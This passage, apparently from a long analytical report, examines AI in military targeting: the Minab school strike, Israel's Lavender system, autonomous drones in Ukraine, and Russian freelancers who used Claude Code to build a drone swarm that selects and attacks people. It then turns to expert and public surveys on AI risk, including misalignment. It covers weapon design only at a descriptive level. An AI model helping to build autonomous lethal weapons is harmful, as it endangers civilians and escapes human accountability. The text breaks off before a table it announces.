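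The UN mission said that the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, which is hard to reconcile with earlier accounts. Semafor's sources described a fixed military compound that had been on a list for years. Both may be correct if a recent tip raised the priority of a building already on the list. But a false tip about a person is a different mistake from an outdated record of a building, and the difference would matter for the argument about software because Albergotti reported that the military's AI mainly helps with unknown or moving targets. If planners were hunting a commander, AI may have played a larger part in the strike than he suggested.

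The US government has rejected the report. In the replies the Associated Press quoted, the White House and the State Department attacked the Human Rights Council and did not dispute specific facts about the school. By mid-September the administration had neither accepted responsibility directly nor released its own findings, so the public still does not know whether anyone requested the pixel-by-pixel comparison, whether a model ranked or recommended the building, or what the reviewers had on their screens when they approved it.

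### Would AI have caught the error?

Albergotti's article attributes the mistake to people and makes the stronger claim that AI would probably not have made it, because software can take in far more information than the current system of human review. A closer look at the satellite images, or just an internet search, could have prevented the disaster.

The claim is plausible as far as finding the school goes. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and Iranian business listings included the school. The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* documents much more online evidence. A language model that could search the web would very likely have found the school, but so would a junior officer who spent ten minutes searching online. Because the task was so easy, the case shows little about any special advantage of AI.

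An analyst had already found the problem. A correct output from an AI checker would have added one more warning, which could have failed in the same two ways as the human warnings. It might have gone into a tool that did not feed the target database, or a commander in a hurry might have bypassed it.

An example with invented figures shows how an AI check could help find errors in a target list and how much human review it would still need. Suppose 20 of the list's 2,000 entries (1 per cent) are now schools, clinics or homes. An AI system compares every entry with recent images and public websites. It catches 18 of the 20 (90 per cent) and wrongly flags 99 of the other 1,980 (5 per cent). People then have to check 117 flagged entries. If each takes an hour, a team of ten working 12-hour days can finish in one day, whereas one person needs nearly ten.

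The staff numbers in the example are real. Zhang (2026), in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, reported that Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one. A different team might handle such flags, but someone has to. In the example, the AI check saves much of the 2,000 hours it would take to go through all 2,000 entries by hand. But the check becomes a formality if only one person is left to read the results and the war starts the next day.

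Central Command seems to have accepted part of Albergotti's argument. After the strike it tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. This is a sensible change if the software checks every target automatically and uses fresh images and independent sources. If it reads the same database as the planners, it will only confirm what the database already says. The change also creates a new risk that a reviewer who sees that the AI has cleared a site will look less carefully at the two bad entries it missed.

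None of these changes requires a commander to stop when a warning appears. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* makes the related complaint that no rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after a strike that gravely harms civilians. Better detection and a duty to act on warnings are separate reforms, and the evidence from Minab suggests that the lack of such a duty was the more serious gap.

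### Did AI make the war too fast?

Some evidence supports the opposing claim that AI did cause the error, by setting a pace that human checking could not match. In March, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) printed a statement that advanced AI tools can turn work that took hours, and sometimes days, "into seconds". Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI* reports that officials added hundreds of locations to the lists of potential targets in the weeks before the war, which greatly increased the number of records to review. CNN's sources said the warnings were bypassed because of haste.

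AI can create such haste even if nobody becomes more careless by nature. Suppose that planners need ten hours to assemble the information for a target and two hours to verify it. Skipping verification lets them prepare targets 1.2 times as fast, which is hardly worth the risk. If software cuts the assembly to six minutes and verification still takes two hours, skipping it makes the work 21 times as fast. Verification now takes up almost all of the preparation time, so a commander who wants a much longer target list has a stronger incentive to skip it.

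It is unclear whether this happened at Minab. CNN's sources described a rush to provide targets for the start of the war, which armies have always wanted in large numbers. Outdated records have also led to disaster without AI. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after intelligence officers mistook it for a Yugoslav arms agency. The embassy had moved three years earlier, but the databases still had its old address. One intelligence officer doubted the target beforehand but could not get the strike stopped. The case resembles Minab closely enough to show that this kind of error can happen without AI-enabled speed, though speed may still have made a difference in 2026.

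People with knowledge of the decision say that commanders put speed before verification, but the claim that AI made them do so is an inference. A proper test would compare how long reviewers spent on each target in this war and in earlier ones, and whether they skipped more checks as the target lists grew. The Pentagon could presumably do this.

The tempo argument is stronger when applied to the whole war than to one building. Albergotti thinks automated targeting may prove safer on average, as he believes driverless cars are, but admits that it could also "make deadly errors at scale". Suppose one human-planned strike in 1,000 hits the wrong building. An air force that can plan 1,000 strikes should expect one such error. If AI halves the error rate but allows 13,500 strikes, the air force should expect nearly seven. Anyone who argues that AI makes bombing more accurate should therefore also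 account for any change in the number of strikes.

There is a little evidence on this from an earlier campaign in Somalia, where the United States first experimented with AI targeting. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found that civilian harm increased after the technology was introduced, and found no evidence that the technology reduced it. This counts against officials' claims that AI has already made strikes more precise. It is weaker evidence that AI caused the increase because, as at Minab, AI was introduced alongside a decision to carry out more strikes, faster. In 2017, the year Project Maven began, the Trump administration also loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia and carried out many more of them.

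### The Chinese ship

In September 2026 CNN reported a case, Keating's main example, in which the error came earlier, before there was a target. An analyst using AI wrote an incorrect intelligence report that a Chinese ship was carrying nuclear components, and American forces came close to boarding the ship.

The analyst erred by passing on a claim without verifying it. Other people chose to give analysts such tools and decided how much checking a report needs before it can start an operation. The software's share of the failure depends on what it did. If it invented the components, it malfunctioned. If it accurately summarised a bad source, or offered a guess that the analyst turned into a statement of fact, most of the failure was human. The finished report might read the same in all three cases, so an officer further up the chain could not have worked out the cause by reading it.

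This case is better evidence than Minab that AI can introduce an error of its own. The record of the school was wrong before any AI used it, whereas this false claim appeared in work that an analyst had done with AI. It was also a near miss. If a routine check prevented the boarding, rather than luck or one stubborn officer, the navy has a procedure worth copying. One case is not enough to show whether intelligence officers write more false reports now than they did before they had chatbots.

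### Lavender

The best-known account of AI in targeting is an investigation of Lavender, a system that the Israeli army used in Gaza to help select people, rather than buildings, as targets. The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published it in +972 Magazine in April 2024, based on anonymous accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war.

According to these officers, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. It was trained on data about known militants, and being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones often could raise a person's score. Commanders set the score above which a person became a possible target. Lowering that threshold added people to the list of possible targets, which had about 37,000 names at its peak.

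The army tested the system before approving it for general use about two weeks into the war. Intelligence staff checked several hundred of its choices by hand and judged about 90 per cent of them correct. Officers said that after the approval they spent around 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. One of them said he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

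If the 10 per cent error rate held for the whole list, it contained about 3,700 people whom the system had wrongly marked. Checking that a target was male would not catch any of the men among them. At 20 seconds per name, reviewing all 37,000 names would take about 206 hours, so five people could approve the list in an ordinary working week. At an hour per name, they would need about three and a half years. Anyone who planned on 20 seconds is unlikely to have expected the reviewers to find many mistakes.

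The system made these errors, but the army had measured and accepted them. One officer also objected that the training data used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers. A system trained on such examples would mark more civil defence workers as operatives even if it learned correctly from the data. So even the part of the harm that looks most like a machine's mistake came partly from how people chose to label the data.

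The army's decision about how many civilian deaths to accept probably mattered more than Lavender's accuracy. The officers said that in the first weeks the army allowed strikes, often on family homes, that were expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant Lavender had marked. Under a limit of 15, a hundred strikes could kill 1,500 civilians even if the software had identified every target correctly. A 10 per cent error rate would mean that ten of the hundred intended targets were the wrong men. Many strikes will have killed fewer people than the limit allowed, but the comparison shows that even a perfectly accurate Lavender would have done little to protect civilians near the targets.

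The army denied the central claims. It said that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources". It also said that analysts must examine each target independently and that commanders assess the expected harm to civilians for each strike.

The two sides agree that software brought together intelligence on individuals and that people approved the strikes. They disagree about whether the software scored people and whether that approval was meaningful. Both accounts place the main responsibility on people rather than the software, and the army's defence does so more than the accusation. If Lavender was only a database and analysts examined every case properly, then people with full information chose every target. If the officers are right,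 the reviewers chose very little, and most of the responsibility belongs to the commanders who set the threshold, the 20-second review time and the limit on civilian deaths.

In an experiment by Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky, Israeli personnel were more sceptical of software than of human intelligence officers, which is some evidence against the view that reviewers simply approve whatever the software recommends. But nobody in an experiment is demanding results, whereas Abraham's sources described constant pressure from their superiors to produce more targets. Someone who distrusts a machine may still approve its recommendation in 20 seconds if they have no more time. The accounts of six anonymous officers cannot establish how typical their experience was, and outsiders have not been able to examine the system. If the army logged when each name reached a reviewer and when the reviewer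 approved it, it could show whether its analysts had time to do the reviews it says they did.

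## Military cases: weapons that select targets themselves

Lavender's reviewers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each name. An autonomous weapon removes even that review. Once someone activates it, it selects and attacks targets without further human action. For years, people argued about such weapons without a well-documented death. Then in the summer of 2026, journalists reported two attacks in the war between Russia and Ukraine, one by each side.

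### Ten drones near Bakhmut

The Ukrainian attack probably took place in mid-2024, near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. It became public in June 2026, when the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy described it to *New Scientist* at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. By his account, Ukraine sent ten quadcopters to the front in a "Terminator mode" (Tom's Hardware, *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*, 2026). They had no link to an operator and sent back no video, so nobody could watch or stop them. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said. Human-piloted drones later inspected the area and found that the swarm had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

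The claim that autonomous drones killed people in a combat test in Ukraine rests largely on the account of one man who makes drones for a living. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the test, and that Ukraine officially prohibits the use of AI in the final stage of an attack. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in Ukraine Combat Test* (2026) nevertheless calls it the "first confirmed instance" of AI systems causing deaths in combat. "Confirmed" is too strong, and it is uncertain whether this was the first case. In 2021 a UN panel reported that fighters in Libya had faced drones able to attack without a link to an operator, though it did not establish whether any drone had killed someone in that mode.

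### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 about six Russian drones flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. One exploded near people who were running for shelter. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48. *The New York Times* published the findings of Ukrainian investigators in August, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out why they think no person was guiding the drones:

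- The drones carried cameras but had no antennas for contact with an operator, and none of the group was transmitting.
- They contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that costs a few hundred dollars.
- The computer was not encrypted. It held terrain images for navigation, and code that showed which kinds of target its developers had trained it to recognise.

The investigators believe that an operator programs the drone to fly to a place such as a petrol station, where the software looks for a particular kind of object, such as propane tanks. The Insider reports that this drone failed to steer around a building near the station and exploded nearby without reaching the tanks.

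The evidence is much better than for Bakhmut because it includes wreckage, code and a known date. All of it comes from one side in the war, but the newspaper's reporters photographed the computers from two drones of this type.

Summaries of the attack tend to exaggerate what the software did. According to the OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), also AI-generated, the drone "independently selected and struck a gas station". The investigators reported that people selected the station and the drone missed. Bad navigation seems to have caused the deaths, rather than software classing the three people as targets. Autonomy may still have mattered, because a pilot with a working video link could have steered around the building or turned away on seeing people.

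Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, writes that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December with drones that use autonomous guidance, and that some Russian designs can also find and select targets. This later attack may or may not be another case of autonomous weapons use, because a drone that finds its own way to coordinates chosen by a person is not an autonomous weapon in the sense used here.

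### Disagreements over how to classify the attacks

| Label | Bakhmut | Zaporizhzhia |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment decision | Someone chose to send drones that nobody could stop | Someone chose to send such drones into a city |
| Misuse | Only if killing enemy soldiers counts | Yes, unless the station was a lawful target |
| Malfunction | None reported | The drone failed to clear a building |

The deployment decisions are the least disputed part of the table. At Bakhmut, somebody deliberately switched the drones to autonomous mode. Ukraine says Russia has been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. If so, somebody chose an inhabited city as a test site.

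The term "misuse" is harder to apply to weapons, because they are meant to cause harm. Whether the harm was lawful is a better test than whether it was deliberate, since every successful attack causes deliberate harm. Soldiers at the front are generally lawful targets, so the Bakhmut attack passes this test, although it may have broken Ukraine's own rule. A petrol station is a lawful target only if it contributes to the fighting, and even then an attacker has to limit the danger to civilians.

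The lawyer Luke Moffett applies two of the labels to Zaporizhzhia. In *Faster, not wiser* (2026), he writes that the drone miscalculated its flight path and that treating all fuel canisters as targets probably amounts to a war crime. The miscalculation explains why these three people died, but anyone near the station was in danger because of the choice of target. If the drone had worked perfectly, it would have blown up propane tanks at a petrol station, perhaps killing more people. An investigator who filed the case under "malfunction" would therefore recommend better steering, which would leave most of the danger in place.

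Nvidia, which makes the drone's computer, does not sell these computers in Russia, but buyers can get them on resale markets, according to Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026). This is plainly misuse from Nvidia's position, even though the computer did roughly what the drone's developers bought it for.

### Drone software written with Claude

AI can also help write a weapon's software. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a small group of Russian freelancers who used the company's programming tool, Claude Code, to develop a swarm of exploding drones. The group started in mid-May and called the project "DronDoc" or "Serafim". Claude helped build the swarm's shared memory, a small language model to decide whether to attack, observe or return to base, and a system that steered by camera and gave the command to detonate.

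The drones' onboard model could select a "person" as a target and detonate without anyone's approval. Anthropic found that the group had designed the drones to do this, so the capability was not a side effect of letting an AI write code. The group also trained an image classifier on Ukrainian combat footage to distinguish "enemy" from "friendly".

Anthropic judged that the freelancers were not a Russian state body. They claimed to have received money from the defence ministry and others, but Anthropic could not verify this. They had tested the swarm in simulation and loaded some code onto real circuit boards, which is far short of a working weapon. Nothing in Anthropic's account connects them with the drone in Zaporizhzhia. Ukraine had found similar wreckage before that attack.

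It is hard to say how much Claude helped. Anthropic says that the people in its weapons cases already had expertise and access to hardware, so the model seems mainly to have saved them programming labour. A group in Yemen, for instance, ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing guidance software, another doing research and a third checking the code. The group then test-fired a rocket, which apparently failed, and asked Claude why within hours. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Reuters that models had become better over the past year at tasks such as optimising drones or missile software, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). The failed test is therefore weak evidence about what a similar group could do with a newer model.

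Anthropic banned the accounts. That stops the groups from using those accounts, but they keep the code they already have.

### Is anyone responsible?

Suppose an autonomous drone kills a farmer because its software takes his tractor for a military truck. The philosopher Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that machines that learn would cause harms for which no person is fairly responsible, since neither their makers nor their operators can predict what they will do. Robert Sparrow applied the idea to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). Put together, the argument runs roughly as follows:

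1. People may fight a war only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths they cause.
2. It is fair to hold people responsible only for what they could control or foresee.
3. Neither the programmer nor the commander can control or foresee which targets an autonomous weapon will choose.
4. The weapon cannot answer for the deaths itself, because punishing it would mean nothing.

Conclusion: nobody can fairly answer for these deaths, so it is wrong to use such weapons.

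The usual reply to the third premise is that the commander who launches the weapon remains answerable. An artillery officer who shells a wood doesn't know exactly who is in it, but we still hold the officer responsible. A commander needs to foresee only the kind of thing likely to happen, and Kokhanovskyy was clear about that: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." If a farmer had been in that field, the people who sent the drones could hardly have called his death unforeseeable.

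The reply also applies to many errors. Suppose tests show that a drone mistakes one tractor in 1,000 for a military truck. A commander who expects the drones to pass 5,000 tractors has accepted about five such attacks, even without knowing which tractors they will hit. Then snow falls, and the drones mistake one tractor in ten. If the developer could easily have tested them in snow but didn't, it was negligent. A commander who knew they were untested in snow and launched them anyway was reckless. A farmer's death has no culprit only if nobody could reasonably have anticipated the problem, in which case it resembles a death caused by an undetectable flaw in a car's brakes.

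Sparrow was thinking of machines far more independent than these drones. If future weapons keep learning in the field, surprises may become normal. But a commander who knows to expect them can decide not to launch, so the moral gap looks fairly narrow.

The legal gap is wider because international criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack, as Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) points out in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*. A commander is therefore unlikely to face prosecution if a drone kills unforeseeably while nobody can observe it. Such a case would also be hard to prove, because a drone without a link to its operator may leave no operator logs or video. Investigators did learn a good deal from the computer in Zaporizhzhia, but only because its makers had not encrypted it.

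Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants enforceable obligations for states that field unpredictable weapons, and liability for the companies that build them. Both have the advantage of not requiring proof of what one officer intended. He is less convincing when he calls the human soldier who makes a deliberate choice an "obsolete legal fiction". He says the operators in Zaporizhzhia selected "a target category, not a victim", but by the investigators' account they also selected a petrol station. Someone made that choice deliberately, and new rules for states and companies should not make it easier to overlook.

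Elke Schwarz, a political theorist, thinks much of this discussion is too concerned with legal compliance. *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (Schwarz, 2026) argues that responsibility in war remains human. Being responsible means answering to other people, which requires treating those affected by force as humans and not as data points. On this view, "responsible AI" design cannot transfer that duty to a machine.

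The Bakhmut attack is a useful test of Schwarz's position, because it may have been lawful and she would still have grounds to object. One could answer that an artillery shell doesn't treat its victims as humans either, so rejecting autonomous drones for that reason would mean rejecting much of modern war. Schwarz may not mind this implication. She wants people to ask whether their present conduct is likely to lead to a more violent future, and that question applies to shells as well as drones.

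### Meaningful human control

People who want to limit autonomous weapons often ask for meaningful human control, a phrase the British campaign group Article 36 popularised from 2013. It means control by a person who understands the system, can intervene in time and can be held responsible. The word "meaningful" is meant to exclude a reviewer who automatically approves whatever the software recommends.

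At Bakhmut, the operators apparently understood what the drones would do, and an investigation could in principle identify who sent them, but nobody could intervene. Nobody could intervene in Zaporizhzhia either, and it is doubtful that the operators there knew how badly the drones handled buildings.

Critics say that requiring a human to be able to intervene after launch would prohibit too much, since nobody can call back an artillery shell. But a shell usually lands within a minute or two, close to the point someone chose, which leaves little time for the situation to change. A drone that searches for half an hour may come across a school bus that was nowhere near when the drone took off. Strict limits on how long and how widely a drone may search could therefore replace some of the protection that a radio link gives.

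Such limits would also partly answer a military objection, which is that an army that insists on a radio link loses the use of its drones wherever the enemy jams heavily. Jamming also creates a structural risk. Small Wars Journal warns that commanders may come to see removing the human as a practical necessity before anyone higher up has approved it, and that each side will feel pressure to copy the other.

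Critics also call the phrase vague, but the alternatives are hardly clearer. The US Defense Department's directive, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That sensibly allows a ship's missile defences to act faster than a person could, but it leaves open what is appropriate for a drone whose signals are being jammed. China usually defines autonomous weapons as only those systems that "do not have any human oversight and cannot be terminated", according to Breaking Defense, so China can support a ban that would exempt nearly everything. The drones at Bakhmut and Zaporizhzhia seem to meet even this definition.

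*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, 2018) sets two conditions for human control, neither of which requires a person to press the button. The system must respond to the reasons people have for and against an action, and it must be possible to trace the outcome to someone who understood the system and their own responsibility for it. An autonomous weapon could in theory meet both conditions, while a human reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each name might not. These conditions seem closer to what people care about, but an inspector would find them much harder to check than whether a weapon has an antenna.

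### Would machines make fewer mistakes?

Human control protects civilians only if soldiers use it well, and some people expect machines to do better. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that a robot need not shoot first to protect itself, does not act out of fear or revenge, and can combine information from many sensors faster than a person. He cited an American survey of troops in Iraq in which about a tenth admitted to mistreating civilians, for example by hitting them or damaging their property unnecessarily.

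Ray Ramos, who led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan, disagrees. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) begins with his own mistake in a battle in August 2009. Twenty hours into the fighting, radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was in one place, and he gave permission to fire. It was the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his own.

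He concedes that AI might have helped by combining the sensor feeds and pointing out contradictions. He objects to letting it make the decision because, in his view, AI computes but does not judge. He argues that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, but not in close combat, where a child crouching by a road could be playing, hurt or planting a bomb.

The story is odd evidence for human judgement, because human judgement failed in it. It is better evidence about responsibility. Ramos answered for the result even though he did not fire and relied on reports he could not check. A commander who launches an autonomous drone could answer for the result in the same way. Tests can measure whether software can tell a crouching child at play from a fighter, and the claim that AI only computes doesn't settle that question.

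His distinction between the ocean and the street is sound for a simpler reason. Suppose an army sends enough drones to attack everyone the software marks as a soldier. One version of the software marks every person. A better version marks 95 per cent of soldiers and 5 per cent of civilians.

| Place | Soldiers | Civilians | Civilian share of victims, first version | Civilian share of victims, better version |
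|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field at the front | 50 | 1 | 2% | 0.1% |
| Village | 50 | 450 | 90% | 32% |

The better version is safer than the crude one in both places, but it is far more dangerous to civilians in the village than the crude version is in the field. Whether such a weapon "errs less than a soldier" depends heavily on where a commander releases it, so a good test result from an empty training range is little evidence of how safe the weapon would be in a town.

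There are no public error rates for autonomous weapons in combat, so nobody can yet make the comparison that Waymo made for driverless cars. At Bakhmut, ten drones reportedly hit a couple of soldiers and a truck, and without video it would be hard to establish what the other drones did. One academic who spoke to *New Scientist* concluded that the test must have shown that keeping humans in the loop is militarily more effective. That would explain why the test was apparently not repeated, but so would Ukraine's rule against such attacks.

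### What Trump and Xi agreed

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by "SI" ("super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes a narrower statement from the same interview, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

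A drone that picks its own target would break the agreement under the version that covers "any" decision. The version that covers a "major" operation might permit both the Bakhmut and the Zaporizhzhia attacks, since neither was a major operation and people launched the drones in each. It would certainly permit a strike like the one on Minab, which people approved. In *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Udinmwen (2026) noted that neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

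The two countries made a more precise agreement in November 2024, when Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported that this appeared in both a White House statement and an official Chinese summary. For the Shenzhen agreement, AsiaOne cites only Bessent's interview. In September 2026 the two governments also agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The channel could be useful if an autonomous weapon mistakenly attacked another country's ship.

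## Surveys of experts and the public

Nobody has error rates for autonomous weapons in combat or a record of past AI takeovers, so comparing such dangers depends partly on judgement. Researchers have asked AI experts how likely each kind of catastrophe is. Pollsters have asked the public narrower questions, mostly about what armies should do with AI, and small changes in the questions have produced very different answers.

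### What 272 experts expected

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026, is the most detailed recent survey of experts on individual AI risks. Its 272 participants needed at least two years' relevant work or three substantial publications to qualify. They answered in three rounds between September and November 2025. After each round they saw everyone's anonymous ratings and reasons and could change their own. Of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers tracked, 163 (20 per cent) completed the survey. Other participants volunteered through a public form or heard about the survey through professional networks.

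The survey covered the 24 kinds of risk in the AI Risk Repository. For each kind, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show what they expected by September 2030. They did this once assuming that nobody takes extra measures against AI risk and once assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective" measures. The table gives the average chance of catastrophe for misalignment and for the five risks with the highest average severity. The 17 per cent figure for misalignment is the 9 per cent that remained plus the reported 8-point fall.

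| Risk | No extra measures | Pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 5–10% |

Misuse for weapons and cyberattacks ranks slightly above misalignment, but the gap is too small to mean much. The uncertainty range for weapons and cyberattacks runs from 15 to 27.5 per cent, which includes the figure for misalignment. The two figures also come from different groups, because experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about. Eighty-four claimed expertise in weapons and cyberattacks, and 125 in misalignment. People who choose to study a danger are probably more worried about it than their colleagues, and this effect could easily be stronger in one group.

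The risk at the top of the table, "dangerous capabilities", covers abilities such as deception, hacking and weapons design, whether the harm comes through a criminal, a misaligned system or a plain failure. Its ranking therefore doesn't favour either the people-first or the machine-first side. This fits the results from AISI's cyber range, where the skill that would help a criminal would also help an agent acting against its instructions.

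Misalignment is not among the five risks with the highest average severity, although the experts gave it a higher chance of catastrophe than false information, which is. They presumably think that false information is almost certain to do substantial damage, whereas misalignment might do very little or a great deal. Unreliable systems, the category closest to malfunction, are not in the top five either.

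In this survey, a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses or a global collapse of democracy. The 21 per cent figure for weapons and cyberattacks is therefore not the probability of more than a million deaths, and part of it may reflect cybercrime that causes only financial losses.

With no extra measures, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. It would also be a mistake to combine these figures, because the same disaster can count under several risks. Treating the 18 risks as independent, with a chance of exactly 10 per cent each, would put the chance of at least one catastrophe at 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85 per cent. The experts never estimated the combined chance.

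All the experts were also free to pick any three risks that worried them most, which avoids the problem of different raters. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by only 27 per cent. Overreliance on AI, the category closest to automation bias, ranked eighth of the 24 for concern but twentieth for severity. An expert could reasonably give both answers if they expected overreliance to cause many mistakes but few disasters.

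The experts agreed more about responsibility. For nearly every risk, including misalignment, they assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments and regulators, and much less to the people AI affects. One dissenter compared AI to knives, arguing that if the law held manufacturers more responsible than users for stabbings, manufacturers would eventually make only blunt knives. The survey defined responsibility as a mixture of duty, ability to act and causal influence, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean blame. Still, the results show that someone can regard the system's behaviour as the danger and expect people to address it.

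These experts have no record of accurate forecasts, and earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than successful forecasters do. In one tournament, forecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at about 3 per cent, though extinction is a far more extreme outcome than a $100 billion loss. The experts' estimates for cyberattacks may now be too low, however, because they finished answering in November 2025, before AI agents attacked real organisations during tests and before two models broke into AISI's hardest network.

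Forecasts of measurable events can be checked later to see who was right. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts, forecasters with strong records and members of the public estimated, among other things, future losses from cybercrime and the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity.

### An older survey of AI researchers

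*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, first published January 2024) reports the best-known earlier survey, conducted in October 2023. The 2,778 respondents, about 15 per cent of those invited, had all published at leading AI venues. More than half thought that six scenarios, including misinformation and authoritarian control, deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern.

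*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that researchers asked about the chance that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" gave a median answer of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. Such a gap can arise if, for example, eight researchers in ten answer 5 per cent and the other two answer 60, which gives a median of 5 and a mean of 16. A newspaper could accurately report either that the typical researcher sees a small risk or that researchers on average see a one-in-six risk.

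Other researchers saw a version that named the cause, human inability to control advanced AI, and their median answer was 10 per cent. This was higher than the median for the version that named no cause, which is inconsistent because losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI could end humanity and cannot be likelier than all of them together. No researcher contradicted themselves, because each saw only one version. Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) notes that, depending on the version, between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent of researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

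Survey results depend even more on who is asked than on how the question is worded. When the organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard University asked their audience nearly the same question beforehand, the median answer was around 50 per cent. People who attend an event about extinction are hardly typical, and AI had also advanced in the two years since the researchers answered.

AI researchers may not be the right experts to ask. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many of them were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety. A researcher who hasn't come across Russell's argument about the off switch may give a low probability of existential catastrophe without having rejected the argument.

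### What worries Americans

The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 American adults online on 25 February 2026 for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank whose funders have included large technology companies. The table, from ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), gives the share who were "very concerned" about each item.

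| Item | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI used to spread misinformation | 56% | 62% | 54% |
| Weapons that select and fire on targets without a human | 54% | 63% | 49% |
| AI used to track people online without their knowledge | 54% | 60% | 52% |
| AI errors in high-stakes military situations, with no human to intervene | 54% | 61% | 51% |
| Government mass surveillance with AI | 53% | 59% | 48% |
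| Other nations' military use of AI against the US | 53% | 55% | 55% |

Misuse and machine error drew about equal concern. All six items were within three percentage points of one another, and the poll's margin of error is plus or minus two points. The most likely explanation is that people who worry about AI worry about all of these risks. Democrats were most concerned about autonomous weapons and Republicans about foreign armies, but the margin of error is larger for each party because the groups are smaller.

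The items also mix sources of risk. Someone who thinks the software is fine but objects to leaving it unsupervised could be very concerned about errors "with no human to intervene", but that concern is about a deployment decision. No item describes a hurried analyst who approves a bad target, or an AI system that pursues its own goals. The poll therefore shows that worry is widespread, but not whether Americans think people or machines are the greater danger.

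The survey's clearest result was support for human control. Seventy-nine per cent of respondents thought a person should always have the final say over lethal force. The figure was 81 per cent among both Democrats and Republicans. Three-quarters said AI was not yet reliable enough to make life-or-death military decisions without human oversight.

### Six military uses in nine countries

Most polls on military AI ask about killer robots, but Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, asked about a wider range of uses. Between late January and early March 2026, Ipsos surveyed 9,000 adults online for them, 1,000 in each of nine countries. Participants rated six uses from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate").

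Three of the uses do not involve lethal force: analysing satellite images to find enemy supply routes, recommending safe evacuation routes, and controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications. The other three involve lethal force: identifying possible targets for air strikes, suggesting attack options during combat, and running a defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units" without human intervention. Within each group, the uses range from advice to full automation. The table gives the average ratings.

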